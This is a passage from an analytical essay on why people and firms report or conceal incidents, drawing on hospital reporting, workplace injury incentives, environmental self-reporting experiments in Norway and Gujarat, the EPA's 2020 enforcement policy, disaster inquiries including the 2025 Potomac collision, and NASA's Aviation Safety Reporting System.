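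The same review includes a survey that points in the opposite direction. In Siddharthan's 2006 study of 15,319 workers at veterans' hospitals, staff who thought management made their safety a priority were less likely to report musculoskeletal pain. Perhaps good managers fixed problems before anyone needed to report them. The reviewers rated this study as low quality, so it isn't strong evidence against follow-up, but it is a reason not to assume that every sign of good management goes with more reporting.

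The change between the two inspector general's reports doesn't show whether follow-up affects reporting either. Hospitals captured a larger share of harm in the second report, even though they investigated a smaller share of what they captured. But much of the newly captured harm came from record reviews and monitoring, which don't depend on whether nurses feel that anyone listens to them.

None of these studies compared how often an employer acted on reports with an independent count of incidents, so the best evidence that responses increase reporting still comes from the experiments in Kampala and Buenos Aires. Judging from the audits, responding to reports in hospitals might do little to increase reporting of the many kinds of harm that staff don't recognise as reportable.

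### Rewards for low injury counts

Employers have their own reasons to keep recorded injuries low, since a company that records many may pay more for insurance, lose contracts and attract inspectors. House Committee on Education and Labor staff also describe bonuses for managers with low injury rates and prizes for workers who go a set time without a recorded injury. These prizes may encourage people to work carefully, but they also give them a reason to hide injuries. Steelworkers described "bloody pocket syndrome", in which people conceal an injury until the end of the shift to avoid discipline.

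Pransky and colleagues studied three industrial sites in *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999). Fewer than 5% of workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% had lost time or needed lighter duties because of one. Managers wanted to reach a target of no reported injuries, which had led to administrative obstacles to reporting. Some workers said they didn't report because they feared reprisals, and others because management had not responded to earlier reports. The researchers concluded that the sites' safety incentives had indirectly discouraged reporting, but said that establishing this more clearly would require comparing similar sites, or data from before and after an incentive scheme began.

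Research on the size of the effect is mixed. Galizzi and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Ruser and Smith of high-hazard factories whose injury records could affect their chance of a full inspection. The added risk of inspection increased under-reporting by only 5–14%, much too little to explain an undercount of a third or more, though bonuses and insurance costs could also increase under-reporting. In Lipscomb's 2013 survey of 1,020 apprentice carpenters, which the review of injury reporting also covers, workers reported less where employers disciplined people for getting injured. Somewhat surprisingly, the review lists prizes for avoiding injury among the factors associated with *more* reporting. Building sites that offer prizes may have more organised safety programmes.

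Rewards for low counts also make it harder to measure the effect of follow-up. A manager whose bonus depends on a low injury rate has a motive to discourage reports and to do little about the ones she receives, since an investigation makes an injury harder to leave off the log. Her workers will report few injuries and complain that nobody responds, but the bonus may have caused both. To isolate the effect of the missing response, a researcher would have to compare workplaces with the same bonus scheme, or see whether reporting recovers when a company scraps its bonuses but handles reports as before.

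## Environmental self-reporting: how firms respond when enforcement is weak or strong

Environmental regulators can't keep an inspector at every site, so they ask polluters to report on themselves. A factory with a permit to discharge wastewater usually takes its own samples and sends in the results. In the United States, facilities that handle toxic chemicals must also tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and their state how much they release into the air, water and soil each year. The EPA publishes the amounts in its Toxics Release Inventory. The inventory covers 581 chemicals, according to *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, though facilities below certain thresholds can file a short form without the details. Companies can also voluntarily report their own violations, usually in the hope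 of a smaller penalty.

A nurse reports a hazard so that somebody will fix it, but the owner of a dye works that pollutes a river already knows about the hazard and could fix it without telling anyone. An honest report mostly brings trouble, so the owner may be glad if the regulator ignores it. The futility of reporting should therefore matter much less to firms than the trade-off in Kaplow and Shavell's model between the cost of reporting a violation and the expected cost of being caught. Weak enforcement can lower either cost, and its effect on reporting depends on which falls further.

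Firms that must report every year can also report a false number. A regulator could receive every report on time and still know very little about the river, so the number of reports is even less informative here than in a hospital.

### Checking what firms say

Firms reported to the Toxics Release Inventory that their toxic air emissions had dropped by large amounts. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared these reports with readings from EPA pollution monitors and found that the monitors did not always show similar reductions.

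That doesn't prove that firms lied. A monitor also picks up chemicals from traffic and from businesses too small to report, and wind can carry a plant's emissions away from the monitor. Plants often estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so some of the reported drop may come from a change in how they estimate. But it does mean that a fall in reported emissions isn't reliable evidence of an equal fall in pollution.

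Some firms didn't report at all. Brehm and Hamilton (1996) described a Minnesota enforcement programme that searched for these firms and found many. They tended to be smaller polluters, so including them hardly changed the total. It would be more worrying if the worst polluters were the ones that didn't report.

A Norwegian experiment is a cleaner test of honesty because the firms that reported on themselves were chosen at random. Telle (2013), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, studied companies that import goods such as toys, electronics and building products from Asia. Norway's environmental agency had rarely checked whether they followed the rules on hazardous substances. When it began checking, it had about 2,000 importers on its list but could audit fewer than 250 a year, so it chose firms at random within groups of similar ones.

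Telle's 2012 working paper covers 114 official visits to importers and 420 self-audits between 2008 and 2010. During a visit, an official filled in a form of about eight pages on the firm's products and its knowledge of the rules. Importers doing a self-audit got the same form in the post and filled it in themselves. Agency staff then read every form and decided whether it showed a violation.

The visits revealed violations at 54% of firms and the self-audits at 30%. Since the two groups should have broken the rules equally often, the self-audits missed about 44% of the offenders that a visit would have caught. Telle calls this evasion, but acknowledges that some firms may not have known the rules. An official on site may also notice different violations from the ones an importer would think to report.

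Audits also seemed to improve behaviour. The agency found violations at 26% of firms it had audited the year before, compared with 41% of the others. A visit reduced the rate by 28 percentage points and a self-audit by 12. However, most of the audits were self-audits, so some of this improvement could come from firms learning what to leave off the form. Telle found much the same effect after adjusting for the type of the later audit, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

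The agency had also sent some importers a letter announcing that it would audit many more firms. The letter had no detectable effect. Auditors found violations at 41% of the firms that got it and 33% of those that didn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Telle suggests this is because the agency normally responds to a first violation with a warning, so a firm that expects a second chance can put off learning the rules until it is caught.

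Firms can have a good reason not to disclose a violation even when disclosure carries no penalty, because a firm that discloses a problem has to fix it. Finding a new supplier of toys, for example, may cost more than a modest fine. This could explain why so many firms failed to disclose their violations, even if a first violation usually leads only to a warning.

### Who keeps a promise to self-police

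Some firms promise the regulator that they will look for their own violations and disclose them. Toffel and Short studied an EPA programme of this kind in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008). They concluded, as quoted in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), that facilities that joined later had fewer accidents that released toxic pollution and received less scrutiny from regulators. Both effects were clear only for facilities that already had a clean record.

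Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that firms with a poor record were significantly less likely to keep their promises to self-regulate. Firms were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Perhaps a firm that promises under threat mainly wants to avoid sanctions.

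Firms chose whether to join the self-policing program, and those that did may have been planning to clean up anyway. Even so, the results suggest that self-policing will save a regulator less money than it hopes, because it works best on the firms that need the least supervision and seems to depend on the inspections the regulator hoped to cut.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

A regulator that can't rely on firms to report honestly can ask someone else to write the report. The Indian state of Gujarat has done this since 1996, when its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and sends the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high pollution may lose the client.

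Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe audit rules that were strict on paper. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors evidently weren't taking all of the measurements they reported.

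The regulator assumed that the reports were unreliable and barely looked at them. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them, but lost. Plants had little reason to pay for accurate reports if nobody was going to read them, and the regulator had little reason to act on false ones. This resembles Trucco's model of Buenos Aires, in which few complaints and little response sustain each other.

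With the regulator's help, the researchers ran an experiment on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a reformed system for two years and left the others to hire auditors as before. The table compares the two systems. The last three rows come from the end of the second year, when engineers measured the same pollutants again at a sample of plants in both groups.

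| | Usual audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in year 1; 35,000 to 52,500 in year 2, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Unannounced repeat measurements of a random 20% of readings |
| Readings over the legal limit, according to the engineers | 44% | 39% |
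| Readings over the legal limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Approximate share of violations that auditors disclosed | 35% | 86% |

The last row is the auditors' figure divided by the engineers'. This ratio is the closest thing to a measure of completeness for this system, but it assumes that auditors rarely reported violations that did not exist. Duflo and colleagues describe the same result as a fall of about 80% in readings falsely reported as meeting the limit.

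The usual auditors obviously fudged their readings of fine particles from boiler chimneys. They placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit and only 7% above it, while the engineers found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. Reformed auditors did better but still fudged some readings, putting 39% of plants in the band when only 14% belonged there.

The reform was a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each part contributed. Of the 34 audit firms in the second year, 15 worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants under the reformed system, so attracting more honest auditors can't be the whole explanation. Reported pollution in the reformed group also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, though the researchers didn't randomise it separately. They doubt that higher fees alone would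 have achieved much, because auditors could have taken the extra money and kept making up numbers.

About six months after the last audit, a survey team measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits, a modest amount relative to the differences between plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had bad records and high readings for other pollutants.

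The way the regulator punished violations explains why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's utilities, compared with fewer than 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities at about one in ten of the plants. Owners of the worst plants had good reason to fear an accurate report, while owners of plants slightly over the limit could usually expect a milder response, such as a letter.

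But that fear may also have kept some plants from filing. Each year, roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit, and the reform didn't clearly change this. Some had closed or said the rules didn't apply to them. However, the difference in pollution between plants under the reform and plants under the usual system was smaller among those that filed. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that especially dirty plants under the usual system were not filing, and point out that the regulator's penalties gave them a reason not to.

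A tentative estimate puts the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. Two years may be too short to tell whether the reform's effects would last, since plants and auditors could eventually learn to bribe the people doing the repeat measurements.

### The EPA's relaxed enforcement in 2020

On March 26, 2020, the EPA announced that it did not expect to penalise firms that missed routine monitoring and reporting because of the COVID-19 pandemic, provided they met certain conditions. The National Law Review reported that the EPA also said it would not later penalise violations the policy covered. The policy ended on August 31, according to EPA's *Frequent Questions About the Temporary COVID-19 Enforcement Policy*.

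The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* explains that the policy did not broadly waive the rules on controlling pollution, and firms still had to report accidental releases. Critics who sometimes called it permission to pollute were therefore overstating it. A better criticism was that a firm could stop monitoring without telling anyone. NRDC's *EPA’s Policy of Ignoring Pollution Comes to an End* describes how NRDC and its allies petitioned the agency to make firms disclose when they had stopped. Without that disclosure, a report could be missing because a technician was sick or because a filter had broken, and outsiders could not tell which.

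Reporting may well have fallen. SkyTruth's *EPA's temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting* (2022) describes a drop in pollution reports that the environmental monitoring group thinks might be linked to the policy. But economic activity also fell, so there may have been less pollution to report. SkyTruth says the policy removed penalties for failing to report pollution events, but the policy excluded accidental releases. If reports of spills fell too, either firms misunderstood the policy or something else caused the drop.

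EDGI's *More Permission to Pollute*, a watchdog group's analysis of EPA records, found that few facilities had claimed the COVID exemption. Perhaps few needed it, or perhaps firms saw no reason to file a claim when they didn't expect enforcement.

Air pollution rose by 13% after the policy in counties with six or more EPA-monitored facilities, according to a study led by Claudia Persico of American University and described in the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *How regulators loosened pollution reins during early days of COVID-19* (2020). State enforcement also weakened in Texas, where the environmental agency pursued 40% fewer violations than in the same period a year earlier, according to Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID*. Firms that expected less enforcement may have polluted more, but these findings don't show whether they concealed it.

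None of this evidence isolates the policy's effect on reporting. The pandemic closed plants and kept technicians and inspectors at home at about the same time. A more convincing study would compare the routine reports that the policy excused with the accident reports that it didn't, at the same plants over the same months. If only the routine reports fell, the policy would be a much more likely cause, although a shortage of technicians could still explain some of the drop.

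### England stops attending minor incidents

The Environment Agency, England's environmental regulator, receives over 100,000 incident reports a year, according to *How the Environment Agency responds to pollution incidents* (2022), a post by Defra, the government department that oversees the agency. The agency sorts incidents into four categories. Categories 1 and 2 are serious or significant, Category 3 is minor, and Category 4 has little or no impact. Farmers Weekly's *Environment Agency cuts back on minor pollution inspections* gives small slurry spills and minor sewage pollution as examples of Categories 3 and 4.

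In January 2022 the press reported on a leaked document in which Environment Agency managers told staff to "shut down" reports of Category 3 and 4 incidents. The agency replied that it recorded and assessed every report, and concentrated its limited resources on the greatest risks. But it had confirmed in a letter to Parliament that it had told staff to respond less to minor incidents, which it said it had no funding to handle. According to *Environment Agency tells staff to ignore reports of low-impact pollution events*, the agency said in its customer service commitment that it would stop telling people who reported incidents what action it took.

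The theory predicts that members of the public would report fewer minor incidents after this. The response of farms and water companies is harder to predict, because reporting a small spill would bring them less trouble than before, but an inspector would also be less likely to discover a spill they kept quiet about. Any company that did report would have more reason to make the spill sound minor.

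The Environment Agency says that companies can't choose their own incident category. Defra's *Environment Agency response to Panorama investigation* (2023) explains that staff assign a provisional category from the information in the first report, often assuming the worst, and a specialist later settles it. But if nobody visits, much of that information may come from the company. Big Issue's *Why ignoring low-impact pollution could be a disaster for the environment* reports that an agency officer told the Guardian it would be "impossible" to judge an incident's severity without going there. The river conservation charity WildFish complained that no record is made without an investigation. The agency's claim that it records every report could still be true, because it can log a phone call about a dirty stream without finding out how many fish died.

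No study appears to isolate the effect of the change on later reporting by companies or the public. One difficulty is that the change had no clear starting date. Defra's *Guardian article on water pollution incident visits* (2020) shows that by December 2020 the agency already presumed it would not attend Category 3 and 4 incidents, so 2021 can't serve as a "before" year. Researchers would also need an independent count of minor spills, which is hard to get when nobody visits them.

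Enforcement against water companies has since become much tougher. The Environment Agency's *Our response to media coverage on incident attendance* (2025) says the agency carried out over 4,600 water company inspections in 2024/25, was on track for 10,000 in 2025/26 and planned 11,500 for 2026/27. It was also attending more of the companies' Category 3 incidents. Since 2015 it had concluded 65 prosecutions of water and sewerage companies, with fines of over £151 million, or about £2.3 million per prosecution. Any rise in recorded pollution in these years may be due to inspectors finding more of it or companies becoming more willing to report what inspectors would find anyway.

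### Public complaints about Chinese factories

People outside a firm can also report its violations, and they don't risk a fine by doing so. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) used a nationwide experiment in China to test what such reports achieve. When firms violated pollution standards, the researchers randomly assigned some to be the subject of a public appeal to the regulator on social media and others to be the subject of a private one.

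Public appeals substantially reduced violations and emissions, while private ones had only a modest effect. Firms in the comparison group did not offset these reductions by polluting more. Visibility itself seems to have mattered, since extra "likes" and "shares" made regulators 40% more likely to reply in writing and 65% more likely to investigate on site, according to *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Buntaine and colleagues think public appeals shifted regulators' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest over pollution.

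Exposure worked here at least partly because it got the regulator to act. Consumers or investors may also have punished the firms, but the increase in investigations suggests that their pressure wasn't necessary. In a country where officials worry less about unrest, or where pollution gets little attention online, a public complaint might achieve no more than a private one.

The experiment doesn't show whether people would keep complaining, because the researchers arranged the appeals. If residents responded as people did in Kampala, those who complained privately and saw little change would be more likely to stop.

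### Penalties, inspections and exposure

The evidence is strongest for inspection as a way to get accurate information. In Gujarat, auditors became far more truthful even though penalties on plants did not increase. Independent measurement made lies easier to detect, and random assignment meant auditors no longer lost business by telling the truth. In Norway, inspectors found violations that firms had left off their own forms.

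Penalties seem to matter more once the regulator has the information. Plants in Gujarat cleaned up where a bad reading was likely to get their electricity cut off, but did little where it would bring only a letter. Norwegian importers ignored the announcement of more audits, possibly because they expected only a warning. Neither experiment varied the penalties at random, so this is an inference from who responded rather than a direct test.

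Publishing a factory's toxic releases gives the firm a reason to reduce them, but if the public depends on the firm's own figures, it also gives the firm a reason to report a smaller number. An AI developer that held the only records of an incident would have the same incentive to underreport. Public pressure is more reliable when outsiders can measure the harm themselves.

Penalties are most likely to suppress disclosure when they rise steeply with the violation a firm reports but failing to report has few consequences, because the worst offenders then gain the most by not reporting. Gujarat had a severe penalty for failing to file, but nearly a third of the plants on the researchers' list still filed nothing. To keep the dirtiest plants from escaping notice by not filing, the regulator would have to find out which of the non-filing plants were exempt or closed, and inspect the rest before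 other plants.

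## Official inquiries and long-running reporting systems

Inquiries into disasters often find that people had reported the hazard, sometimes for years, to managers who could have removed it. An inquiry can demand documents and question witnesses, so it can sometimes trace a warning from the person who gave it to the person who neither acted on it nor passed it on.

### Mid Staffordshire and Texas City

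Between 2005 and 2008, the main hospital in Stafford, England, gave many of its patients appalling care. Staff left people without enough to eat or drink and did not respond when they asked for help getting to the toilet. Robert Francis, a senior barrister, led two inquiries into what had gone wrong. The first found that managers ignored staff warnings about care and workloads, and that staff feared for their jobs, according to *Patient neglect in healthcare institutions*, a systematic review.

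The second, the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), put most of the blame on the hospital's board. The board did not listen enough to patients and staff or make sure that anyone corrected the faults they pointed out. It focused on national targets, its budget and its application for foundation trust status, which gives an NHS hospital more independence. The authorities that oversaw the hospital also took no effective action for years. Francis found that they tended to give good news more weight than signs of trouble, so they might well have welcomed a fall in reports.

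Being ignored may have discouraged staff from giving further warnings, but the inquiry's main findings can't establish that, because staff also had reason to be afraid. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary who set up the second inquiry, told Parliament that earlier investigations had found a culture of fear in which staff felt unable to report concerns. A nurse who said nothing could have been afraid, convinced that reporting was useless, or both. A group of patients and relatives who kept complaining did the most to expose the hospital. They had a strong personal reason to persist and, unlike staff, didn't depend on the hospital for a salary.

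An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined safety at BP's five American refineries and published its findings in 2007. It concluded that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. A refinery can prevent most slips and cuts while its pressure equipment decays, so the injury rate did not measure that risk.

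The Baker panel also thought that BP's system probably led to under-reporting of incidents and near misses, and that the company's investigations did not reliably find the underlying causes. Workers could therefore see managers respond to a report and then see the same kind of failure again. But the panel studied BP's safety culture rather than the warnings before this explosion, so its findings don't show whether workers at Texas City reported less after managers ignored their warnings.

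### The collision near Washington

The third disaster is much better documented. On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet came in to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a year later. According to the report, the helicopter was following a charted route along the river's east bank, which passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below a landing plane, and closer still if it strayed from the bank.

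The airport's controllers had recognised the danger twelve years earlier. In 2013, after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, a working group of controllers asked the tower's manager to move the route east, over a motorway. One member knew of no formal reply. Another recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The investigators could not obtain any record of the requests or any replies.

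The controllers again suggested moving the route, and in 2022 they also made a more modest proposal to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and also employs the controllers, rejected this because its charting rules reserved the word "hotspot" for places on the ground. Good feedback explains why no action was taken, and the FAA did give a reason, but it had nothing to do with whether helicopters and planes might collide there.

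On March 14, 2025, 44 days after the collision, the FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts.

Pilots and controllers had also reported close calls through several separate systems. The table shows how many of those reports involved a plane and a helicopter near this airport.

| Who reported, and to whom | Period | Plane–helicopter close calls | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, voluntarily, to their airline and the FAA | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 of 16,116 reports | 17.9 |
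| Controllers, voluntarily, to the FAA | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 of 520 | 2.1 |
| Controllers, as a legal or job duty, to the FAA | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 of 172,518 | 8.2 |
| Pilots and controllers, to the FAA's near-collision database | Jan 1987–Mar 2021 | 30 | 0.9 |
| Anyone in aviation, voluntarily, to NASA | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Army personnel, voluntarily, to the Army | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 |

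Some of these reports may describe the same event. Reporting continued until at least April 2024, when an airline pilot told NASA about a collision warning triggered by a helicopter about 300 feet below and suggested better separation of helicopter and airplane traffic. The published averages don't show whether reporting rose or fell over the years.

Radar data showed many more close encounters, but the FAA examined it in this way only after the accident. Helicopters on two of the river routes came within 500 feet of planes 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. Comparing that figure with the pilots' 18 reports a year doesn't fairly measure how complete the reporting was, because a pilot who has the helicopter in sight may not consider it a close call, and another may never find out how close it came.

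According to the final report, the 15,214 close encounters near the airport were counted from radar data. In each, a plane and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. But in March 2025 FlightGlobal quoted the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that the data came from a voluntary reporting system. The FAA failed to look for a pattern in data it already had, but it did not ignore 15,214 reports from pilots.

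The NTSB found several reasons why so much information led to little action. Airliners carry a device that gives pilots commands to climb or descend to avoid hitting another aircraft, but it does not give those commands below about 900 feet. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, required its pilots to report the commands but not the milder warnings that come before them. Pilots therefore often did not have to report conflicts near the runway, where there was the least room for error.

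The FAA also had software that picked out risky encounters from radar data. From June 2022 to May 2025, it flagged 874 in the area, and FAA staff classified none of them as a near mid-air collision. According to the NTSB, the reviewers mostly considered whether anyone had broken a rule, rather than how dangerous the encounter was.

Helicopter operators, meanwhile, were mostly unaware that they were setting off alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. This small example suggests that some of the danger persisted because nobody had passed on the reports, rather than because the people who could reduce it refused to.

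The NTSB's probable cause finding, quoted by AVweb, includes the FAA's "failure to regularly review and evaluate helicopter routes and available data". FAA rules required annual reviews of the route chart, but the agency could not produce documentation of any.

### Ignored reports that led to nothing

Investigators searched for warnings about helicopters because a helicopter had just hit a plane. Before the collision, one in every 190 airline pilots' reports about the airport described a close call with a helicopter. PSA Airlines was already watching the airport, but for mistakes on the ground and planes entering runways without permission. By one common measure, the airport looked safer than average. Pilots there received 13.9 commands to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally.

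Suppose a regulator ignores a thousand local proposals to change routes, and one of those routes later has a fatal collision. An inquiry will correctly find that the regulator ignored a warning. But the other 999 proposals may have concerned risks too small to justify the cost, and no inquiry will examine them. Inquiries also leave out prevented disasters, because nobody can identify the passengers who would have died if a manager hadn't moved a route.

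The inquiries into Mid Staffordshire, Texas City and Washington therefore can't show how often an ignored report ends in disaster, though they are much better at showing how organisations lose warnings. To measure the frequency, a researcher would have to take a random sample of old reports, without knowing which hazards later killed anyone, and follow them all. The same design could test whether people whose reports got no answer later reported less, which none of the three inquiries established.

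### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The United States created its best-known reporting system after a warning failed to reach the pilots who needed it. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots but had no way to tell TWA's.

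The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began on April 15, 1976. The FAA funds it, but NASA runs it so that people don't have to report to the agency that could punish them.

A report starts when someone in aviation, usually a pilot, describes an incident or hazard to NASA. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina gives a typical case. He was flying in California when another radio call blocked the part of a controller's message that would have told him whether he was "cleared" to enter restricted airspace or should "remain clear" of it. He guessed wrong and briefly flew through a corner of it. Nothing happened, but the same misunderstanding could have been much more serious in heavier traffic.

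A NASA analyst with experience in the relevant branch of aviation reads each report and removes anything that could identify the person who sent it. The reporter gets back a dated slip as proof of filing, so NASA doesn't have to keep the name.

The slip matters because filing a report gives a pilot some immunity. Federal rules stop the FAA from using a report to NASA as evidence against the person who filed it, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. If the FAA learns about a violation in another way, such as from radar, it can still record it. But it will generally waive the penalty if the pilot broke the rule by accident rather than deliberately and sent NASA a report within ten days.

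If a report suggests a hazard that needs fixing, NASA sends an alert to the organisation responsible, such as an airport or a manufacturer. NASA does not check whether the report is true and has no power to order a repair. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* describes the system's purpose as getting information to authorities who can investigate and decide whether to act. NASA also publishes many of the de-identified accounts in a searchable database, conducts studies, and sends a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, that retells selected incidents. The newsletter gets over 1.5 million reads a year.

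NASA has received more than 2.3 million aviation safety reports since 1976 and has sent over 8,150 alerts. It received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to AIN (2025). In February 2026 it received 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of these, private and other general aviation pilots 16% and flight attendants 15%. Air traffic controllers sent 266. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, including 13 about airports and eight about air traffic control.

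NASA credits the system with helping to bring about several important changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. This account comes from the system's own anniversary newsletter, so it is favorable to the system, and other bodies also contributed to these changes. It is still good evidence that people have kept sending reports for fifty years, which many hospital systems cannot expect.

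The steady volume of reports to NASA also helps interpret other counts. When voluntary reports to a smaller American programme for charter operators dipped in 2025, the foundation that runs it offered several explanations, including safer flying and lower participation. AIN suggested that lower participation might be more likely, because reports to NASA had stayed high.

### Protection or visible use?

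ASRS might have kept its reporters because it protects them or because they can see that it uses their reports. Most pilots probably don't file to get a particular hazard fixed. In February 2026 NASA sent one alert for every 246 reports. If a pilot counted only an alert as success, her *p* in the formula from the theory section would be about 0.4%. With the same burden of 3, a correction would have to be worth over 700 to her to justify a report, compared with 10 for the nurse's near miss. This understates *p*, since one alert can draw on several reports and a pilot may be pleased to see her story in *CALLBACK*. But even if ten times as many reports led to something she valued, *p* would still be only about 4%.

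Immunity explains much more because, unlike a promise not to punish the reporter, it can leave people better off for reporting a mistake than for hiding it. A nurse with confidentiality is, at best, no worse off for reporting hers. A pilot who has accidentally broken a rule is better off reporting it, since the report may save her from a suspended licence if the FAA finds out. She benefits even if nobody reads past the first line. In the formula, this benefit is part of *d*, along with duty, and a large enough *d* keeps people reporting forever.

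Accascina's explanation is that NASA offered "a credible place to tell the truth", though he also mentions the immunity pilots get for filing. A reader replied that this immunity is why the system works. Neither account can settle the question, since Accascina is a single pilot remembering his motives and the reader says he isn't a pilot.

Immunity can't easily account for all of the reports, though. Flight attendants sent 1,302 in February 2026, and they are probably much less likely than pilots to face an FAA penalty. Many reports also reach NASA through airlines' own programmes, so some of the volume reflects how airlines handle reports rather than individual decisions to write to NASA. A good test would compare reports in which people admit to a violation with reports that only describe a hazard the reporter didn't cause, such as a confusing runway sign. If the immunity rules became less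 generous and only the first kind declined, immunity would be the main reason people had sent those reports.

The Army's experience shows that a lack of punishment is not enough to get people to report hazards. The NTSB found that pilots in the helicopter's brigade generally felt comfortable raising safety concerns with their commanders. Yet none of them had filed any hazard reports in the year before the collision, and nobody had ever used the Army's near-miss system to report a close call near the airport. This suggests that fear was not the main obstacle.

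The pilots didn't tell investigators why they filed so little. The NTSB mentions the usual reasons from research on pilots, which are the effort involved, fear, and doubt that reports improve anything. The pilots may also have mentioned problems in person and left the paperwork to their safety officers. Those officers had little time to respond. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. In 2025 the Army began sending every report to the unit's safety officer, who must respond in some way. If reports increase, the responses may not be the reason, because the crash has surely made pilots more alert to close calls.

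Airline pilots and controllers near Washington had non-punitive systems for voluntary reports, but saw very little visible result from reporting the hazard posed by the helicopter route. The tower's controllers said they were comfortable using their system. Elsewhere in the FAA's air traffic organisation, some staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would talk to investigators only once her retirement was final. The tower's controllers filed about 40 voluntary reports a year on all subjects, even though the FAA repeatedly failed to move the route. Perhaps they kept reporting because the FAA dealt with other problems they reported, or because they considered it part of the job.

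Hospital data can't separate the two explanations either. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety* compared reporting rates at English hospital trusts with staff survey responses. Rates were higher where staff said the trust kept reports confidential, gave feedback and made changes, and lower where they said it punished people who reported. Trusts that do one of these things well probably do the others well too.

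NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) for American railways, together with the Federal Railroad Administration. C3RS puts more effort into showing results locally. After NASA removes the names, a team from the railway's management, its unions and the regulator reviews the reports and recommends changes. A train driver who reports a badly placed signal may therefore see it moved, while a pilot's alert goes to an authority she may never deal with. But a railway gets the protection and the review team at the same time when it joins, so a later rise in reports would not show which caused it.

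Protection that comes with a personal benefit seems able to sustain a large volume of reports even when reporters see no result from most of them. The drawback is that a fall in reports no longer serves as a warning that they are being ignored. Nurses whose hospital ignores them may file fewer reports, and an attentive manager might notice and ask why. Pilots have immunity as a reason to keep filing even if the regulator ignores them, so the number of reports stays high.

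Protection can also make reports harder to use. Much of the data on close calls near Washington was held in a confidential sharing programme, and even the NTSB received only high-level summaries of the pilots' and controllers' voluntary reports. The controllers' union had agreements to share reports with 35 airlines but with no military operators, and the Army did not take part in the sharing programme. ASRS partly avoids this problem by publishing its accounts without names. Anyone could read the 33 accounts of close calls near the airport, but the Army did not routinely use even public safety information.

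### Collecting reports and investigating them

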